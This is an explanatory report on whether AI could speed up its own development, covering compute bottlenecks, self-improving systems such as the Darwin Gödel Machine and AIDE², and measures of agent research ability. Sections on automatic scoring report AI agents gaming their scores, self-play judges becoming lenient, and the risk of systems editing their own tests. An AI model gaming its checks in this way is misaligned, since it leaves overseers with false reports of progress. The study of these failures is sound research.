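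The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold while the largest models come to need a hundred times as many calculations, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period in the data, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. If the price that matters is that of a calculation, which fell, this suggests that the companies readily used compute in place of labour. If it is that of a frontier experiment, which rose, this suggests that they couldn't do without the compute.

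Neither version is convincing. The first has better data, but if it were right, allowing for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer. The second depends heavily on research compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe. They had one press report that OpenAI's research compute was a third of its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Because that number then can't respond to the price of an experiment, the estimate will tend to make experiments look irreplaceable.

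The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, which seems right. The model in a newer paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

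### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research probably lies between about 0.83 and 1, above most of the economic estimates. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour many thousands of times. Estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise around what is plentiful. A factory might take years to do this, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

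The economic studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress at an imaginary company if all its researchers were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the effect of more capable researchers, which studies of manufacturing leave out.

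Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and needs chips only to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs grow together, so neither becomes scarce, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1, whatever the elasticity.

Better algorithms can't make up for limited computing power if the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest models. They let a company do more with each experiment, but they also let it build a more capable largest model, so the number of experiments at that scale stays the same. Davidson replies that researchers may learn to predict large-scale results from smaller and smaller trials. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though training runs have grown much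 faster than the world's supply of AI chips, which has sharply reduced the number of possible near-frontier experiments. That is good evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.8, because the number of researchers was also growing and could have made up some of the difference.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that, because the formula treats labour and compute alike, people in a world with one slow researcher could use it to argue that billions of superintelligences would speed up AI progress only about fourfold. People whose only computer was a man with an abacus could make the same argument about modern chips. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments varied by a factor of about 100 million, while research labour varied by a factor of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000. If the elasticity were low throughout, extra compute should have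 become almost useless during that period unless labour had started out very abundant.

More efficient code would help too, but some of those gains have a low limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum speed, researchers can at most double its speed.

The choice of experiments has more room for improvement. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that decides how to divide its effort among research directions. With the same budget of generated text, the agent scored higher than a rival system on a set of code optimisation tasks while making fewer attempts.

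However, AI agents have often chosen experiments badly. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), five agents could divide a fixed amount of compute among experiments of different sizes, and most did worse than without that freedom. GPT-5.4 was the only one to improve, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot and did worse. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that moving an agent to much faster chips brought no consistent improvement because its experiments were poorly designed. Better judgment would have helped these agents more than extra computing power. These results provide little evidence about how much progress researchers who already choose well could make without more compute.

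Davidson thinks a compute bottleneck would probably not stop an intelligence explosion early on, but could do so after software had improved by a few orders of magnitude. He may be understating the bottleneck's early effect. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, the bottom of his range, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research about 10 times faster. At an elasticity of 1, the same increase makes it 32 times faster.

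He puts the chance of a software explosion at 10% to 40%, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, that growth equals more than ten years of algorithmic progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a much lower threshold, giving about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

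### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments can make up for limited computing power only if their results hold for large models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible.

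The researchers took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. The components they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold. Published estimates for other inventions, such as better training data, added less than another tenfold. In total, they found a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

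Gundlach and colleagues then trained older and newer designs at a range of sizes. Before 2017, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which processes text one piece at a time. The transformer, which today's language models use, needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest score and 29 times less to reach a better one, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run. If that trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage reaches 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text provides a further 3.7-fold gain.

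Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, when every doubling is counted equally. The total reconstructed gain was 3,360-fold, still less than the original estimate.

An invention that helps in large training runs may look unimpressive in a small one, or even make a small model worse. Researchers who can run only small experiments might therefore discard an invention as important as the transformer. Because such inventions help more at larger scale, some of what looked like steady algorithmic progress came from companies buying more compute, which increased the benefit of inventions they already had.

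The 352-fold figure is uncertain because it is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights to vastly larger training runs. Researchers have also spent much less time learning to scale up LSTMs than transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study covers inventions up to 2023, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length.

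AI progress wouldn't necessarily stop if computing power stopped growing. A leading company already trains at large scale, so a new invention as good as the transformer would bring it a large gain immediately. The company would miss only the further gains that come as training budgets grow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that when progress depends on scale, a large fixed training budget can allow much more improvement than a small one.

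Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a harder limit with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Beyond that point, better algorithms don't raise capability unless the company also trains with more compute.

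They also offer a more hopeful reading of the same history. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find other kinds of algorithms. The record can't show which reading is right, because training budgets grew throughout.

### The supply of chips and power

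In practice, computing power is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two years and a hundredfold increase takes nearly four. At the 2.6-fold rate that Epoch AI found for a recent year, a tenfold increase takes almost two and a half years.

In the formula, the ceiling rises in proportion to compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.8, a laboratory with ten times as many chips could do up to 160 times as much research as today, compared with up to 16 times with its current chips. So a compute bottleneck would make the speed of research depend on the supply of chips, but it wouldn't stop research. New chips would arrive too slowly, though, to make much difference to an explosion that lasted only a few months.

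Nobody can quickly make the supply of computing power grow much faster. A new chip factory takes years to build, and large power plants and grid connections often do too. Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run at once and how soon they get results. It said that chip production, power grid expansion and the capacity of connections between chips could limit AI, although it didn't think a stall was likely. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* describes a video in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that demand for the company's products was making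 it hard to invest in research.

In September, OpenAI called compute "another gating factor" for research. The company's AI agents also use chips that its experiments could otherwise use. According to a July statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of OpenAI's research compute going to its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models after finding preliminary evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use of chips for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments to run, which suggests that the chips are valuable to them. However, the elasticity depends on how useful those experiments were, and OpenAI's figures don't show that.

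### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would vary research labour and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of each, but warn that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

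The survey probably wouldn't settle much, because few managers could guess precisely enough to distinguish a low elasticity from a high one. As the table shows, doubling labour raises research output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2. With 100 times the labour, output roughly doubles if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises about 30-fold if it is 2. A company could test an increase that large with AI agents, though it couldn't hire that many researchers for a trial.

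A decisive experiment would give some groups of agents 100 times as much research labour as others and, separately, give some groups ten times as much compute for experiments. Varying both would show how much each contributes to progress, as well as how easily one can replace the other. *TasteVal* (2026) describes a small set-up that experimenters could adapt. One AI agent chooses the experiments, and another writes and runs the code. To get the best score they can, they have 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip, to be used within 120 hours.

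The organisers would then have to try each group's best methods in larger and larger training runs, up to the frontier. If they tested only small models, they couldn't tell which of Whitfill and Wu's two versions was right. Ho and Whitfill note that this last step needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

Even then, some people might not accept the result. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that experts at a workshop disagreed about whether AI progress would accelerate or level off. They warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two sides make different assumptions about how AI research works. If extra agents achieved little, for example, someone who expects an intelligence explosion could say that smarter agents would have chosen better experiments. The company could test that by repeating the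 trial with each new generation of models and checking whether extra agents bring larger gains.

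## How do existing self-improving systems work?

Researchers can already study, on a small scale, whether each generation of AI is better at improving AI than the last. They have built systems in which a language model proposes a change to AI software, a computer tests the change, and the system keeps it if the score goes up. Some change a model's weights by training it on its own output. Others change a program the model has written, the scaffold around the model, or the code that trains another model.

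### Recursion and ordinary optimisation

According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), self-improvement is recursive when a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A fixed program that tunes engine designs doesn't qualify, because even if it produces a much better engine after a thousand rounds, it is no better at tuning in the last round than in the first. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a similar distinction that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made in 2015. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. The same paper finds no deployed system that has convincingly reached the strong level.

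A system may be able to edit its improver, the part that proposes changes, without making the improver any better. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a "swap test" to check whether the improver has got better. Researchers give an early and a late version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare the systems they produce on tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

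Suppose an improver raises a coding agent's score from 20% to 30% in its first round, and from 50% to 55% in its tenth. The later gain is smaller, but the agent probably had fewer easy faults left to fix by then. A fairer test starts the first-round and tenth-round versions of the improver on the same 20% agent. If the first-round version raises the score to 30% and the tenth-round version raises it to 40%, the improver itself has improved. To show that self-improvement compounds, researchers would have to repeat this test over many rounds and find that the improver's gains keep growing.

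Few researchers have run even one such test. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies, including 90 that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 made some related comparison, but only four compared earlier and later improvers from the same start on the same budget. Of the 90 self-described recursive self-improvement studies, 60% tested the result on tasks they hadn't used to select changes, and 22% checked the results of two or more full runs. Most of the evidence in this field is therefore about better products rather than better improvers.

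### Models that train on their own output

A model can write its own training data if something removes the bad examples. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) did this in 2022. A language model works through many questions with known answers and writes out its reasoning. When it gets a question wrong, it receives the right answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. A program throws away any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, and the researchers train the model on the rest. The retrained model then attempts the questions again and can solve some it couldn't before, which gives it new examples to learn from.

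In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 project at Meta, the model writes several answers to each request, grades them itself, and trains to prefer the ones it graded highest. Because this method needs no answer key, the model can learn from requests that have no single right answer, such as a request for advice.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) classes both STaR and self-rewarding models as training loops on self-generated data. They partly meet the test for recursion, because the improved model generates the next round's training data. In self-rewarding models, the grading can improve too, since the same model writes and grades the answers. But people designed the training procedure, and it doesn't change between rounds. Today's reinforcement learning on maths and programming tasks still uses the idea behind STaR.

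A poor filter does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a model trains on its own answers, and the filter accepts every right answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. If the model gets 80 out of 100 easy problems right, it will train on 80 right answers and four wrong ones. On harder problems, where it most needs to improve, it might get only five out of 100 right, and would then train on five right answers and 19 wrong ones.

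Training on a model's output can make the next model worse even when the output contains no mistakes, because it can reduce variety. If one answer in 200 uses an unusual method, and the next model trains on 100 answers, there is about a 60% chance that none of them uses it. The next model and its successors may then never use that method. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model on its own data, or having it play against itself, narrowed its output or lowered its performance.

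In one self-play experiment, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's answers, but their accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same. Either the answers got better at satisfying the judge or the judge became more lenient. Without the answer key, both would have looked like progress. The programs that taught themselves to play Go and chess at a superhuman level didn't have this problem, because the rules of the game determine who wins.

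### Evolving programs

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, uses Google's Gemini models to search for better programs without changing the models' weights. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that runs each candidate and returns a score. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of candidate programs. In each round, it shows some of the better ones to the Gemini models, which write modified versions. The evaluator scores these, and AlphaEvolve uses the best in later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

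Google used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made an important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Optimizing the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. AlphaEvolve also found a program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for transformers, by up to 32.5%.

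These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size but small as steps in a self-improvement loop. If a 23% speed-up saved only 1% of training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the total, so even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. To halve Gemini's training time, Google would need about 70 separate savings of 1% each.

AlphaEvolve contributes to its own improvement indirectly, by making it cheaper to train Gemini, the model that proposes its changes. This helps AlphaEvolve only if Google uses the savings to build a better Gemini and then puts that model into AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve's rules for selecting and testing programs stay the same. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* classes systems with fixed outer rules like these as precursors to recursive self-improvement.

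The savings have since spread to more of Google's hardware and software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google regularly uses the agent to help design its next generation of AI chips, which is part of the slower chip design loop. The agent also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

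In 2003, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program designed to be able to rewrite all of itself. It starts with a formal description of its own code, its hardware and its goal. While one part works on ordinary problems, another searches for mathematical proofs about possible rewrites, including ones that would replace the proof searcher. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine makes a change only after proving that the change will increase expected utility, a measure of how well the machine will achieve its goal. The proof has to take later rewrites into account, so a change that helped now but made future improvement harder wouldn't qualify.

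Such a machine would improve itself recursively, with a guarantee that each change helps, but nobody can write the proofs for a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool seems bound to help, but it might confuse the model that the agent runs on. The paper's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), therefore tests changes by experiment instead of proving that they help.

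The DGM starts with one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any version that still works and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

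After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The weights never changed, so all of the gain came from the scaffold, which acquired more precise editing tools, made several attempts at each task and used another model to choose the best one. The improvements also carried over to a different model. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

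Keeping the weaker versions mattered. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its early gains soon tapered off. This suggests that the DGM's later agents were better at making improvements, although comparing two whole runs is weaker evidence than a swap test.

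The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at rewriting itself. That is plausible for coding agents, but an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't get better at editing its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

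Other systems make the improver itself editable. An early example, STOP, is a program that improves programs and can be run on its own code (*What Improves, Who Drives It*, 2026). *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the DGM to make its improver editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

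One hyperagent's records cover two rounds of this process. Its task was to predict whether a conference would accept a research paper. Generation 64 was right 61% of the time and accepted 53% of papers, while generation 55 had been right 63% of the time but was too harsh. The hyperagent tried to combine the strengths of both. The changes in generation 65 went too far, and generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and was right only 52% of the time. The hyperagent noted the cause in a memory file it had created. In the next round, it wrote explicit criteria for rejection and set a target of 62% to 64%. Across five runs, the best agents reached a median accuracy of 71% on new papers.

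Zhang and colleagues then ran something close to a swap test. They used meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to build agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. For 50 rounds, the meta agents could change the task agent but not themselves. The table gives the median gain in accuracy.

| Meta agent | Task agent | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
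| Original | Evolved | 10 points |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, so the improver had become better at improving agents, even in an unfamiliar field. Agents from the original DGM line showed no such transfer. But the 62 points overstate the improver's progress. The original task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and any meta agent that fixed this would have produced a large jump. The evolved improver gave the system a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the final level. When Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance.

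The model's weights, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that accelerates itself or continues without limit.

### Agents that edit training code

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, set an agent to work on the code that trains a small language model. In his program, autoresearch, the agent repeatedly edits the training code, runs a short training session and measures how well the resulting model predicts text it hasn't seen. It keeps the edit if the score improves and otherwise restores the old code. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour on one chip. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped.

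Karpathy then applied the changes to a larger model from the same project, *nanochat*. The project tracks the record time for training a model that outperforms GPT-2 on eight advanced chips. The first round of autoresearch cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round started from the improved code. By 14 March the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a third-party summary of the project.

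| | Training time | Reduction in this round |
|---|---|---|
| Before autoresearch | 2.02 hours | |
| After the first round | 1.80 hours | 11% |
| After the second round | 1.65 hours | 8% |

The second round made a smaller gain than the first, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend. The agent ran on a separate, far more capable model, so its changes to nanochat didn't improve the agent itself. The nanochat models are much too weak to do research (Karpathy compares talking to one with talking to a kindergartener). By the test for recursion, this is ordinary optimisation, although done by a very capable AI.

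Just before autoresearch began, Karpathy and another contributor switched nanochat to a better set of training text. This one human decision cut the record time by 44 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for both rounds of autoresearch combined.

The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, covers more of the research process. It proposes an idea in machine learning, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and writes a paper about the results, which an automatic reviewer then grades. The grade is the weak point, because in the *Hyperagents* experiments the reviewer from the system's second version predicted conferences' decisions correctly 63% of the time, not far above the 52% that a hyperagent got by accepting almost every paper. The AI Scientist also doesn't get better at research by writing a good paper unless someone uses the finding to improve the system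 or its model.

Training methods discovered on small models are sometimes used to train large ones. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. An early record introduced Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. If an agent discovered something as useful as Muon, the next generation of agents could run on models trained with it, which would make the loop recursive.

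AI agents share the credit with people for four of the 77 records. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea, but they look much like other recent records, most of which people set without help from agents. One agent, Station, discovered that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a fault that people had missed for months. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate contributions still produced about a 21-fold speed-up out of the total 31-fold. But the list of records leaves out failed attempts, the agents' computing costs and how much direction people gave them, so we can't tell from it how productive the agents were.

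More recent systems have done better in such contests. Backlist's *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* (2026) reproduces a researcher's announcement that a system at the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had the best results on nanochat, the nanoGPT speedrun and a set of kernel tasks. The company used the same system, unadapted, for all three.

AIDE² is the closest of these designs to recursion, because it applies the method to the research agent itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a range of AI research tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold to get better results from the same budget. During one eight-day run without human help, AIDE² found seven successive improvements, accepting each one only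 after results improved on data the research agent never saw.

The seven improvements are good evidence that AI can make a research agent more efficient, but they don't show whether the improved agent is also better at improving research agents. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the AIDE² experiments did not decisively show that its outer improver beats a strong baseline.

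### The automatic score

All these systems need an automatic score because they make far more changes than people could judge. At an hour each, assessing the 700 experiments in Karpathy's two-day run would take a researcher about four months of full-time work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that every kind of self-improving system depends on the reliability of the signal used to decide what to keep. The clearest successes are therefore faster kernels, shorter training times and working code, which a computer can measure.

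Even a score that hasn't been gamed varies by chance, and a system that makes many attempts will pick out the lucky ones. If 700 changes have no real effect but chance makes one in a hundred look like an improvement, the system will keep about seven useless changes. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which up to 20.7% of the changes that existing methods accepted were false improvements. A stricter procedure reduced that share to zero.

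Self-improving systems sometimes accept harmful changes. The company Prime Intellect let agents run their own experiments in a speedrun for training methods, then removed the accepted changes one at a time to see which ones mattered. In one especially thorough round, the removals shortened training by about 20 steps because some of the changes had been slowing it down. A loop that only adds what seems to help can therefore accumulate faults, which become harder to find as the code grows.

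Gaming the test is a worse problem than bad luck, because more searching makes it more likely. An agent could raise its test score by finding a better method or by training on the test questions. Even if only one proposed change in a thousand games the test, a search that tries thousands will probably find one, and the system will keep it because it scores well. In a robotics study that Chen and colleagues describe, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the target task.

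Testing on hidden data helps reduce gaming. On a separate family of tasks, AIDE²'s original research agent gamed the score 55% of the time, the evolved agent 32%, and an agent designed by people 39%. The loop may have reduced gaming because tricks that worked only on the visible data didn't help an agent pass the hidden test. But 32% is still high for a system that would have to run without supervision. Hidden tests also can't catch every kind of gaming. If the same model judges both the visible and the hidden tasks, a trick that earns an undeserved score on one set will probably work on the other.

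A fully recursive system would presumably also improve its tests, since better agents need harder tasks and more accurate grading. But a system that can edit its own tests can also raise its score by making them easier. Zhang and colleagues prevented the hyperagents from changing the evaluation, partly for safety, and acknowledge that this limits how far the system can modify itself. Someone outside the system still has to decide what counts as an improvement.

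In *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, says that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". Yang argues that if an AI can't tell whether its new version is better, the process may stop after the first round. Jeff Clune, who worked on both the DGM and hyperagents, is more optimistic. He thinks solutions already exist for every obstacle and only need refining. The experiments support him for tasks with a measurable result. But none of these systems has yet shown a score for choosing research goals or judging unfamiliar ideas that is reliable enough to run the loop without people.

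## Can language models now do the research that produces a better model?

Language models can now carry out many well-defined experiments as well as skilled people can, and sometimes better. They can also propose experiments. In two studies their methods beat those of human researchers, although people had given the models a score to aim for. The evidence is weakest for judgments such as which problems to work on and when to give up on an approach.

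Suppose a company wants to train its models more cheaply. The work includes carrying out experiments, such as rewriting a slow program and timing it, and proposing experiments, such as testing a training method that might need less data. It also includes deciding whether cheaper training is worth the team's time this year.

### Carrying out a set experiment

Anthropic gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. According to Anthropic, a skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

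The size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already worked hard on the code behind frontier models, so this result doesn't mean that Claude could make Anthropic's own training runs 52 times faster. When Google's AlphaEvolve improved such code, it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The comparison between Claude models is more useful, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is fair for a single working day, but Anthropic gives no figure for the speed-up a person could reach in a month.

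METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a similar test of people working with AI. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own tools. But the pilot covered only one task and did not compare either model with working unaided.

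Models have also become good at reproducing published results. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, a model gets a paper's code and data and has to rerun the code and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than discovering one, but researchers often have to do it before they can build on someone else's work.

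Real engineering problems are less tidy than benchmarks. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally need two or three days. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of open-ended problems like this one, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, so the trend is probably more reliable than the exact percentage.

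The broadest measure of this kind of ability is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent has a predicted 50% chance of success. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the average time of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success at each length.

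A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

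In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. Horizons have been doubling about every four months, down from every seven. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, the most METR could reliably measure with its tasks at the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a wider set of tasks, including much longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

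The trend is more certain than the number of hours. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ a lot in speed, and a systematic error as large as that difference would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 16 hours into about 7 or 37. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

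Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason to discount some of the early growth in time horizons, but not the growth since 2025, which was in the range above 30 minutes, where longer tasks are harder.

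A more serious problem is that METR's tasks, unlike most research, are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have an automatic test of success. The people whose times METR uses as a baseline are also new to each task, so someone who knew the project well would often finish sooner. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can replace 16 hours of an experienced researcher's work.

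An agent can also pass an automatic test without doing the job properly. METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of several open-source projects would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed the tests in a version of SWE-bench. That study dates from March 2026, so newer agents may do better, but the same problem affects any benchmark that is scored automatically.

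*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, uses models' benchmark scores to predict the time horizons METR would find, then compares these estimates with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Some of the gap may come from different ways of timing people, since a task that takes an experienced employee two hours can take a newcomer a whole day. That alone could hardly explain a factor of 33, so agents must be much less dependable on real work than on METR's tasks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its models in November.

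How companies train models helps explain the gap. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in those two areas, and may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Much of AI research is programming, so models have become very good at that part of it.

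### Proposing experiments

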